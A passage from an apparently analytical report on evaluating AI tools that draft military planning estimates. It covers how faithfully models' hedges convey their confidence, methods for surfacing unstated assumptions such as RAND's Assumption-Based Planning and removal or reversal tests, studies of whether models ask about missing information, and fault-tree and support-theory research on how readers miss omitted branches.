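where c is the judge's estimate of implied confidence and u is the model's own confidence, estimated from 20 further answers to the same question. F is therefore 1 minus the average size of the model gap. It ignores the direction of the gap, so too much hedging costs as much as too little. It also ignores the evidence: in the earlier example, the flat sentence about the police scores 0.95 despite an evidence gap of 30 points.

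The estimate of u depends on what counts as disagreement. Yona and colleagues counted answers that contradicted the claim, while Liu and colleagues checked whether each answer supported it. Suppose a model writes ten new drafts of the evacuation estimate. Four say the police will stay, one says they will leave, and five don't mention them. The model's confidence that the police will stay is 90% if only contradictions count against the claim, but 40% if drafts that don't mention the police also count against it.

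To compare models, the researchers averaged F across all levels of u, giving each level equal weight. A model that never hedges has a c of 1, so its F equals u, which averages 0.5 over the range from 0 to 1. Five models from OpenAI and Google scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they answered decisively whether their confidence was high or low. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged high-confidence answers and stated low-confidence ones flatly.

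*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions for each set, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, and the exact wording of the instruction made little difference. More elaborate prompts, tested on five of the models, raised scores by up to 0.08. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy made the wording much less faithful, with scores between 0.10 and 0.29.

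Liu and colleagues then had one model write instructions for another to reflect on its own confidence before answering. They report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

The scale has a weakness that matters here. Consider a model that hedges every claim so that readers are always 50% sure. Its average distance from u is 0.25, so it scores

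$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.5 - u| \, du = 0.75$$

This is higher than the original study's best result of 0.70, even though the hedges contain no information. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 could therefore come from more hedging rather than better-placed hedging. A tester should also report the correlation between c and u, which was weak in the original study and for most models in *MetaFaith*.

### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

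A model might use hedges in an unusual but consistent way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 80% sure, a headquarters could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

The researchers told each model to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's own confidence in the sentences that contained it. They did the same for sentences without a hedge, treating "no hedge" as a marker too. If a model is 90%, 80% and 70% confident in three sentences with "I think", the value of "I think" is 80% for that set. They kept only markers that appeared at least ten times.

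They used each average to predict the model's confidence when it used the same marker on new questions. The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model, when the new questions came from the same set, and by 12 to 29 points when they came from a different set. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 to 26 points. A headquarters that learned how much confidence "likely" indicates in a tool's logistics estimates could therefore misread the word in an intelligence estimate.

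The models seemed to rank their markers consistently, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The table shows how closely the order of markers agreed between sets of questions, where 1 means the order was identical.

| Model | All markers | Without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
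| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, whether they hedge is more informative than which hedge they use. Larger models were more consistent across sets, but their markers also differed less in meaning. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between markers was 8% of their average value. If that average were 85%, most hedges would lie within about 7 points of it.

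The reflective instructions from *MetaFaith* made the markers even less distinct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the average to 13%. Instructions that make a model hedge more like a person may therefore reduce the differences between its hedges.

These results come from short answers, and Liu and Cohan say that longer texts need separate study. Newer models have since come out. A tester can repeat the analysis on planning drafts, but may need hundreds of drafts from a single tool before each hedge has appeared often enough to analyze.

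### Allowing for military style

Military writers leave out hedges as a matter of style, so a judge trained on newspaper comments could rate nearly every sentence in a staff estimate as expressing 95% confidence or more. The tester would then need a baseline for comparison.

Estimates written by officers provide a baseline for the tool's. The officers should work from the same packets as the tool, with the same format and word limit. Finished estimates from the files are less suitable because their caveats may have been edited out and their packets may be missing. If the wording conveys an average confidence of 92% in the officers' drafts and 94% in the tool's, the tool sounds about as confident as the officers. But if the packets support only 70%, both sets of drafts mislead the commander. The comparison can therefore show that a tool is no worse than current practice, but not that it is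 well calibrated.

The packet is the better baseline for finding hedges that disappeared during drafting. The tester matches each claim in the draft to the line it came from and scores both with the same judge. In this invented example, the judge gives an unhedged sentence 95%:

| Packet | Draft | Packet score | Draft score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge should carry the convoy. | The river bridge carries the convoy. | 70% | 95% | +25 |
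| The police will probably stay. | Host-nation police keep the route open. | 65% | 95% | +30 |
| There are 1,200 evacuees. | COA 1 moves 1,200 evacuees. | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The last row, which compares only the number of evacuees, shows why the comparison is fairer than a count of hedges. The draft gives the number without a hedge, but so does its source. MA-Bench detects a claim made more certain than its source only if an expert listed that mistake in advance, whereas this comparison covers every claim the tester can match to a source.

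If the judge scores every sentence 5 points too high, the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. If it scores only unhedged sentences too high, it overstates the effect of every dropped hedge. In the bridge example, if the judge gives 95% where officers say 90%, the true change in score is 20 points rather than 25.

Attributions need the same check, because a draft that drops "the liaison officer reports" loses no hedge but still hardens the claim.

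A positive change is sometimes justified. If two engineers inspected the bridge separately and each wrote "should carry", a firmer sentence may be reasonable. But matching the draft to the more confident of two conflicting reports hides the disagreement. In both cases a person should decide what the packet as a whole supports. The tester should also list claims that match nothing in the packet, since the drafter must have inferred or invented them.

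### Rewriting to add hedges

Once a tester can score wording, it is tempting to let a model correct it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does this by adjusting a confidence score and then finding hedges that match it. The score can come from the answer's wording or from how many of 20 answers to the same question agree. The adjustment is

$$\mu' = \sigma(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b)$$

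where μ is the original score and μ′ the corrected one. The logit function stretches probabilities onto an unlimited scale, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers chose w and b using the first 30% of each set of questions, where they knew which answers were right. For each remaining answer, the program picks 30 hedges with means close to μ′, keeps the five whose curves fit best, and gives them to a model that rewrites the answer.

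The researchers tested five open models on three sets of questions. The table gives the average calibration error in points. The figure in brackets is how often a correct answer sounded more certain than an incorrect one; guessing would give 50%.

| Questions | Original answers | Model told to hedge | Rewritten using wording | Rewritten using agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21 (51%) | 18 (57%) | 13 (53%) | 10 (64%) |
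| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 32 (50%) | 31 (52%) | 18 (49%) | 13 (59%) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 37 (61%) | 35 (63%) | 22 (60%) | 20 (66%) |

Telling the models to hedge did little. Rewriting based on the original wording cut the calibration error by about 40%, but correct answers sounded no surer than before. This can happen because, if the original wording contains no information about which answers are right, the best w in the formula is close to zero. Every answer then gets the same confidence, σ(b), which is roughly the share of answers that are right. The average confidence is correct, but the reader still can't tell which answers to doubt.

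Yona and colleagues had warned of this result. If a model cannot distinguish its true claims from its false ones, calibrating it makes it hedge every claim equally, and the hedges become useless. In the evacuation estimate, this would produce "The bridge should carry the convoy. Police should keep the route open. Risk should be low." The commander could not tell from these sentences that the police are the weak point.

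Agreement between answers worked better because it contained some information about which ones were right. But the same three small models rated the lexicon and scored the rewritten answers, so the results show that those models scored the new hedges as intended, though people may interpret them differently.

The paper's other measure, Faithfulness Divergence, estimates how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. It penalises a wrong answer more heavily when the judges agreed that it sounded confident. In one comparison, confident wrong answers averaged 2.93 when the judges agreed about the wording and 0.49 when they did not, though the first group also sounded somewhat more confident. The measure is a poor target for staff writing because a drafter could improve the score by choosing words that different officers interpret in different ways.

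A rewriter that hedges plans based on agreement between drafts will leave the police sentence unhedged if every draft contains it, whatever the record of past alerts shows. It should instead use the packet's own hedges or the probability the evidence supports. It should not hedge orders, because "B Company will probably guard the bridge" would confuse the company.

Even a well-chosen hedge gives the commander little to act on. "The police will probably stay" matches the evidence, but "The police stayed in 12 of the last 20 alerts" also gives the reason for the doubt, and a liaison officer can check whether anything has changed since.

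## Finding assumptions the text does not state

If a plan depends on good weather but never mentions weather, scoring its wording cannot reveal that dependence. A tester has to work out what must be true for the plan to succeed, then check how the draft treats each condition. Planners and intelligence analysts have methods for this that also work on a model's draft.

### What doctrine asks of an assumption

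The US joint planning manual, JP 5-0, sets nearly the same tests for an assumption as NATO does. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* quotes the manual as calling for assumptions that are "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue".

The assumption "Host-nation police keep the route open" is logical if it fits what the staff knows about the police, and realistic if the police have enough people and are willing to stay. It is necessary only if planning cannot go on without it. If the commander has a spare company that could guard the route, the planners can assign that company and drop the assumption.

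These tests determine whether planners may use an assumption, but they don't measure how likely it is to hold. They also apply to one assumption at a time. If a plan needs ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, each would pass as realistic, but the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

NATO requires branch planning when an assumption proves false. The Small Wars Journal article similarly advises planners to list possible branches by considering how each assumption might fail. Neither rule helps with an assumption that nobody has noticed. Marshall, in *Joint Force Quarterly*, gives the example of Germany's Schlieffen Plan in the First World War, which wrongly assumed that Britain would stay out and that France would fall in six weeks. He counts both among the assumptions that planners neither tested nor prepared a branch for.

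A draft can also include a doubt outside its list of assumptions. NATO tells planners to identify conditions that are essential to success but beyond the commander's influence, and to list gaps in critical information. A tester should check these parts of the draft before recording an assumption as missing.

### Declared, written as fact, or absent

"We assume that the port stays open" is a declared assumption. "Host-nation police keep the route open" is an assumption written as fact. The evacuation estimate also depends on the weather allowing the convoy to move, but the text does not state this assumption.

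*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, also distinguishes assumptions by how they arise. A higher headquarters may impose a declared assumption, or the planners may choose it themselves. An undeclared assumption may be unrecognised, or it may be suppressed, in which case the planners know about it but leave it out. One Army concept from 1990 depended on a separate Army still existing 15 years later, but its writers did not state this. A model is unlikely to find a suppressed assumption if the staff has also kept it out of the packet.

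Dewar and colleagues define assumptions more broadly than doctrine does. They count "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption because the figure, though it looks factual, comes from indirect measurement. By that standard, the figure of 1,200 evacuees is also an assumption unless someone has counted them.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning to help the Army plan up to 30 years ahead. It starts from an existing plan and looks for ways that plan could fail, so it suits a reviewer who has just received a draft. It has five steps, shown here with invented examples from the evacuation:

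1. **Identify the important assumptions.** An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false. The evacuation needs a new plan if the police leave, but not if their commander is replaced.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Over 36 hours, a flood could plausibly close the bridge, while gradual corrosion could not.
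3. **Define signposts.** These are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening, such as police families leaving the city.
4. **Define shaping actions.** These help an assumption to hold, or to fail if failure would be welcome. The commander could station a liaison officer at police headquarters.
5. **Define hedging actions.** Planners imagine that the assumption has failed and ask what they could do now to prepare. They might put a company on standby to take over the checkpoints.

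The last three steps all depend on the first two, but planners can do them in any order.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking at each choice in a plan and asking what would have to be true of the world for it to be right. In the evacuation estimate, people go to the port first and the airfield is kept in reserve. That makes sense if ships can take 1,200 people in the time available, but this assumption appears nowhere in the estimate. Another clue is heavy reliance on something with no discussion of what to do if it fails.

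When the RAND team applied the method to the Army's 1990 concept, they found 15 explicit and 8 implicit assumptions, and the concept's writers agreed with the list. Among the examples in the report, the team thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, the concept would have been in serious trouble. This is only one document, but it suggests that a reviewer who checks only the stated assumptions may miss the important ones.

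The evidence that the method improves plans is weak. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that following one plan over time would not prove it without a competing plan for comparison. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and call it a success because parts of the Army adopted it.

In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar admits that it is hard to count surprises that never happened, so he offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar says that a typical application of assumption-based planning finds at least one or two undeclared assumptions that are important and vulnerable.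 However, he helped create the method, and these cases can't show whether an ordinary careful review would have found the same assumptions.

Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check. They write down their current judgement and list everything it depends on, stated or not. For each item they ask why it must be true and what could make it false, then keep the items the judgement could not stand without. A reviewer can do this with a one-page estimate in under an hour. There seems to be little controlled evidence that the check makes judgements more accurate, so the main reason to use it is that it is quick.

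### Comparing a draft with an expert list

The simplest test of a model's draft is to have planners read the packet and list the assumptions that any sound plan would need. The tester then marks whether the draft declares each one as an assumption, states it as fact or omits it. *MA-Bench* graded assumptions similarly, and the models it tested included 42% of the required points.

An expert list has gaps of its own. If two planners work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed:

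$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of assumptions that appear on both lists, and N is the estimated total. If one planner lists 12 assumptions and the other 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so they have probably missed about one.

This formula assumes that the planners' oversights are unrelated. Officers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. In the War College exercise where nobody raised Taiwan until the end, two students' lists might have matched perfectly while both omitted Taiwan. Including someone from another specialty or country helps.

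### Removing a fact from the packet

A removal test checks whether a model flags missing information. For example, the tester deletes an engineer's report on a bridge, asks for a new draft, and looks in it for any sign that the bridge's strength is unknown. The report's findings may also appear in other documents, such as the logistics annex, so the tester has to delete them everywhere.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, ran a similar test on mathematical and logical problems. They mapped the steps from each problem's conditions to its answer, removed or altered a condition the answer depended on, and rewrote the problem so that it still looked complete. Their five categories of response also apply to the bridge example. The sentences below are invented, and the values are the rewards the researchers used to train models.

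| Response | What a draft might contain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | The river bridge carries the convoy. | −1.0 |
| Explicit assumption | We assume that the river bridge carries the convoy. | −0.3 |
| Abstention | The packet does not allow an assessment of the route. | 0.3 |
| Conditional answer | If the bridge is rated at 40 tonnes or more, the convoy can cross. | 0.6 |
| Question | What is the bridge's load rating? | 1.0 |

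Staff work needs a different ranking of responses. Tong and colleagues penalise an explicit assumption because a maths problem with a missing number has no single answer. Planners often have to continue without the missing information, and doctrine allows this if they declare the assumption. A response that declares its assumption and notes the missing report should therefore score high, and abstention should score low because a commander still needs a plan.

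For a large test, a language model can separate sentences that say information is missing from those that merely state an assumption. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for this. "We assume that the bridge holds" would not count as noticing a gap, but "The packet has no bridge rating, so we assume that the bridge holds" would. The researchers checked the prompt against more than 700 sentences that one of them had labelled by hand. Those sentences came from a small model's reasoning, so a tester should check the prompt on a sample of staff prose before relying on it.

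The tester also needs drafts written from the complete packet, because a model that writes "bridge rating unknown" in every draft would pass the removal test without reading the packet.

A removal test covers only facts that were in the packet. If the packet never had a weather forecast, the tester can't delete one, and the test won't show that the draft leaves out weather. The tester also has to guess which facts matter, because a draft doesn't have to mention that a fact is missing if the plan doesn't need it.

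### Reversing a condition

In a reversal test, the tester changes a fact to its opposite and leaves everything else the same. Here, the tester edits the liaison officer's notes to record that the police left their posts in 18 of the last 20 alerts. If the new draft no longer uses the road, or adds soldiers to guard it, the original plan depended on the police, even if it did not state this. The test directly applies RAND's definition of an important assumption, because it shows whether the plan changes when the assumption is false.

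The tester needs more than one draft of each version because a model can recommend different courses of action from the same packet. Suppose it recommends COA 1 in 18 of 20 drafts when the police are reliable and in 17 of 20 when they are not. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so there is no sign that the model used the information, which is a serious fault if COA 1 needs the police. A drop from 18 to 4 would show that the model used it, and the tester could then check whether the original drafts told the commander how much depended on the police.

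An unchanged plan can also be correct, for example if soldiers were already guarding the road. The test changes one condition at a time, so it can miss conditions that matter only in combination. Closing the airfield may change nothing while the port is open, but be disastrous if both close. Like removal, reversal works only for conditions the tester has thought of. There seem to be no published results from reversal tests of military plans, so a tester would have nothing to compare a tool's score with.

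### Whether models notice missing information

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether models notice gaps in simpler tasks. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that were unsolvable because exactly one fact was missing, and had them choose from a list the question that would supply it. The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school mathematics. The best score was 50% on logic problems and 47% on planning problems, which involved rearranging stacks of blocks. A simple search program scored 94% on the planning problems when allowed to search ten steps deep.

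Even when the researchers kept only the planning problems that a model could solve with complete information, the best score rose to just 54%. Models also tended not to answer "not sure" on planning problems when they had that option. The tests ended in March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model that can solve a problem may still fail to see what is missing from it.

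Newer models still rarely ask questions unprompted. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests based on real messages to a commercial assistant. The models asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of cases where important information was missing, and larger models did not clearly do better. Answering without asking is often reasonable in a casual chat, where the user can correct the answer, but it is riskier in a staff estimate, whose reader may not know what was missing.

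The problem seems to be partly habit. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. The study also found that giving models retrieved documents made them less likely to ask or to say that they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A planning packet is a large set of documents, so it could have the same effect. Before drafting begins, a headquarters could try using a separate prompt to ask the model only what the packet fails to establish.

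Training can make a model better or worse at handling problems with missing or altered conditions. Tong and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 274 such problems. It scored 22.8 before reinforcement learning, 8.7 after training only on problems with definite answers, and 51.7 after training that included incomplete problems. On a set of ordinary school mathematics problems, the version trained with incomplete problems was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.9% for the version trained only on problems with definite answers. The 274 problems fell into the same five categories as the training, which probably raised the 51.7 score.

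Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask questions. The model asked about more than 88% of vague requests and, they report, did not ask too often when a request was complete. In both training and testing, a simulated user had the missing information and gave it when the model asked the right question. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), which also trained models to stop and ask, warns that real users may refuse, be unsure or give only part of the answer. A staff officer, for example, may not know the bridge's rating either. The model then has to write the draft and mark the gap, which these studies did not test.

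*When and What to Ask* (2026) comes closest to a method for packets. Its benchmark removes or blurs details in a request and lists every missing point the model must raise. A second part inserts false claims to see whether the model corrects them. A tester could do both with a packet, for example by deleting the bridge rating in one version and giving a wrong one in another.

### The sample estimate's chance of success

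Suppose the road move in COA 1 needs four conditions to hold. The probabilities are invented for this calculation and replace those in earlier examples. Each applies only if the conditions above it are met, so 0.80 is the chance that the police stay if the bridge holds.

| Condition | Probability | How the estimate treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge holds | 0.95 | Written as fact |
| The police stay | 0.80 | Written as fact |
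| The port stays open | 0.90 | Acknowledged in "If the port closes" |
| The weather allows the move | 0.85 | Absent |

The chance that all four hold is the product:

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 0.58$$

A staff could defend each of the four assumptions as realistic by itself, but about two times in five, at least one of them will fail.

A reader who takes the estimate literally would treat the bridge and the police as certain, overlook the weather, and see only the port as a risk. That reader would put the chance at 0.90, which is 32 points too high. Stating the bridge and police assumptions with their probabilities would lower the figure to 0.68, and adding the weather would lower it to 0.58. The two assumptions written as fact therefore account for about 22 points of the error, and the missing one for about 10. These shares are approximate because they depend on the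 order of correction. If the tester corrected the weather first, its share would be about 13 or 14 points.

Multiplying is correct here because each probability takes the earlier conditions into account. Staffs seldom produce numbers like that. More often the engineer estimates the bridge, the liaison officer estimates the police, and neither knows what the other assumed. If the same four figures are separate estimates and nobody knows how the conditions are related, they only put limits on the answer:

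$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i - 3\right) \le P(\text{all four hold}) \le \min_i p_i$$

The probability that all four conditions hold is between 0.50 and 0.80. It is 0.50 if the failures never coincide, because their chances of 5%, 20%, 10% and 15% then add up to 50%. It reaches 0.80, the probability that the police stay, if the other conditions fail only when the police leave as well.

Even with a range as wide as 0.50 to 0.80, a reader who is 90% sure of success is at least 10 points too confident, however the conditions are related. To narrow the range, the staff should ask whether the conditions tend to fail together. A storm that floods the bridge and closes the port makes the two failures overlap, so the chance that all the conditions hold is higher than if the failures were unrelated.

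The chance that these four conditions all hold is 0.58, which may differ from the chance that the evacuation succeeds. The chance of success could be lower because the evacuation also depends on other unstated conditions, such as having enough vehicles. It could be higher if the airfield can replace the port.

### Requiring a list of assumptions

Making the tool list its assumptions in every draft may help, but it doesn't solve the problem. In MA-Bench, models were prompted for such a list and still missed most of the required points. There seems to be no direct comparison of plans written with and without one.

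A list can also show other people how the planners were thinking. Dewar recommends presenting it with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because this invites a newcomer to add something obvious that the planners forgot. He says that this reveals some of the most critical undeclared assumptions. For example, a logistics officer who sees the bridge, the police and the port on a list might well ask about the weather.

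The list of assumptions can become a formality. A model can always produce five plausible assumptions that would fit almost any operation, such as "communications remain available" and "higher headquarters provides support". A commander who sees a full section may conclude that someone has examined the plan, so a generic list could leave readers more confident than no list at all. Asking for more entries makes this worse. The Small Wars Journal article tells planners to keep the list short, and Dewar and colleagues keep only assumptions that would change the plan if they failed.

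Each entry should therefore include the part of the plan that depends on the assumption, the sign that the assumption is failing, and what the force will do then. For the police, an entry might read: "We assume that the police hold the route until the last vehicle passes. They left in 4 of the last 20 alerts. If they abandon a checkpoint, B Company takes it over." The main text has to change as well, because if it still contains "Host-nation police keep the route open", a commander who reads only the first page will not learn that the police might leave.

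A tester can detect a rote list of assumptions by giving the model two versions of the packet, one with the engineer's report and one without. If the list is the same both times, the model did not base it on the packet.

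## Finding missing branches

A complete list of assumptions shows a commander what could go wrong, but a plan also needs branches to deal with those failures. The evacuation estimate has only one branch, the move to the airfield. A reader who sees only that branch will probably give too little weight to the other ways the road move could fail. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with car faults and medical diagnoses.

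### The car that wouldn't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into categories. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter, gives the details. Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each category caused. One group saw six categories plus "all other problems". A second group saw the same tree with three of the six removed. Both groups were warned in the instructions that the categories shown probably didn't cover everything.

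| Category | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

People who could see the three removed categories gave them a total of 39 points. With the pruned tree, "all other problems" should therefore have risen from 7.8 to 46.8, but it reached only 14.0. The students gave most of the missing points to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel system and engine categories instead, put "other" at 22.7 when it should have been 61.1.

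Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake, putting "other" at 21.5 when it should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing points to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. However, only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. An experienced commander will probably do better than a lay reader, but may still underestimate what a plan leaves out.

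In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This result is more worrying for planning. If the evacuation estimate doesn't mention that the police might leave, its reader may worry too much about the port and still be too confident about the evacuation as a whole.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under "other", or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The last explanation could matter more for a staff estimate than for a car's fault tree, because commanders expect their staff to have looked for the serious risks.

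### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). They assume that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where s is support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for each description. Splitting a description into its parts (the theory calls this unpacking) can raise its support but should never lower it:

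$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n)$$

Suppose a reader assigns 9 units of support to "the evacuation succeeds" and 1 to "the evacuation fails", and so judges the chance of success to be 90%. If the text instead describes failure as "the bridge is lost, the police leave, the port closes, the weather stops the move, or something else goes wrong", the reader's support for failure might rise to 4. The judged chance of success would then fall to 9/13, or 69%, although the facts are the same.

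Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They gave 59 junior hospital doctors a case of abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The other half, who had three more diagnoses to consider, gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

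Longer lists also changed decisions. In another of the experiments, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. 20% recommended a head scan when the text named only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions. A commander might be more willing to put a company on standby after reading that the police could leave.

The theory also predicts that the chances people give for an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. The researchers asked some students for the chance that a heart patient would survive a hospital stay and others for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%. Reversing a question in a reader test therefore won't expose a missing branch, because readers who put success at 90% will put failure at about 10% even if they never considered the police.

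### When a longer list backfires

Later studies suggest that adding branches doesn't always make readers more cautious. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students about people such as Sarah, an eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". Others judged "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, the average judgment was 56.2 with no example and 57.3 with a typical one like tarantulas. It fell to 44.6 with an untypical one like horses, contrary to support theory. Adding a far-fetched branch to a plan could therefore make failure seem less likely.

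Giving each branch its own small probability can have the same effect. In one experiment, people learned that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who also saw the figure split among seven kinds of flea, at around 8% each, judged infection less likely. In *Who Shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) found that a minority of people caused much of this drop, and that some of them had averaged the small figures instead of adding them. In the researchers' first experiment, participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no such effect. A plan that gives a probability for each branch should therefore also state the total.

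*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of related experiments, was mostly successful. It confirmed that how a question divides the possible outcomes affects people's estimates, but the effects were weaker than in the original experiments and some did not reappear.

None of these experiments used plans. Unlike a cause in a fault tree, a branch in a plan offers a remedy as well as naming a problem, so it might reassure readers. Adding a branch could therefore raise or lower their confidence in the plan. A tester can measure the effect by giving officers two versions of an estimate, with and without a branch for the police, and asking for the chance of success.

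### Building a reference set

To find the branches a draft lacks, the tester needs a list of ways the plan could fail, made without looking at the draft. The list should combine several sources, because each misses different failures.

1. **Define failure.** For COA 1, it could mean that fewer than 1,200 evacuees reach the port by road within 36 hours.
2. **Ask an expert panel.** Planners from several specialties separately list the ways the course of action could fail.
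3. **Search wargame records.** The tester notes every event that forced a team to change a similar plan. An opponent trying to win may have caused problems that no panel would list.
4. **Collect model drafts.** Several models each produce many lists of possible failures from the same packet, in separate sessions so that no list influences another. The tester keeps every branch that appears in any of them.
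5. **Merge and screen the entries.** Two entries count as one if the same response would deal with both, such as "the approach road floods" and "the bridge is under water". The panel removes impossible entries and adds combinations, such as a storm that closes both the bridge and the airfield.
6. **Estimate probabilities**, using a simulation or the panel's judgement.

The tool under test should not contribute to step 4, because its blind spots would then influence the standard. But if its draft contains a sound branch that everyone else missed, the tester should add that branch to the set and credit the draft for it.

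### How varied model drafts are

The third source takes little effort, but it only helps if the drafts differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models give similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the paper described the results as forming two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

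In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and disagreed with that description. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 responses and the weaver in only 13.6%, but the responses contained 37 different comparisons. They also criticise the original paper's similarity measure, which counted texts as converging when they scored above 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. A tester should therefore compare the branches in the drafts and ignore how similar the wording is.

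Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody had compared the models with people answering the same prompts. A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than those of two people. The other eight pairs each included one of two very small models that often wrote nonsense outside English. This study also used a similarity score, so it doesn't show how many ideas the models shared.

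In the metaphor experiment, many of the rarer comparisons came from responses that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 never appeared in a response that gave only one. None of the three studies involved military plans, but asking a model for a list of ways the evacuation could fail may similarly turn up more branches than asking it for a finished plan 50 times.

Rewording the prompt helped less. Among responses that a model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% with the best prompts. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that could have been chance.

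### Estimating what every draft missed

The overlap formula for two planners' lists has a counterpart for many drafts, which uses the branches that appear only once or twice. If new drafts keep producing branches that no other draft contains, there are probably more to find. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and one of their formulas is

$$M \approx \frac{f_1(f_1 - 1)}{2(f_2 + 1)}$$

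Here f₁ is the number of branches that appear in exactly one draft, f₂ is the number that appear in exactly two, and M is the estimated number that appear in none. Suppose 20 drafts contain 14 different branches, of which six appear in only one draft and two appear in exactly two. Then M is 30/6, so the drafts have probably missed about five branches.

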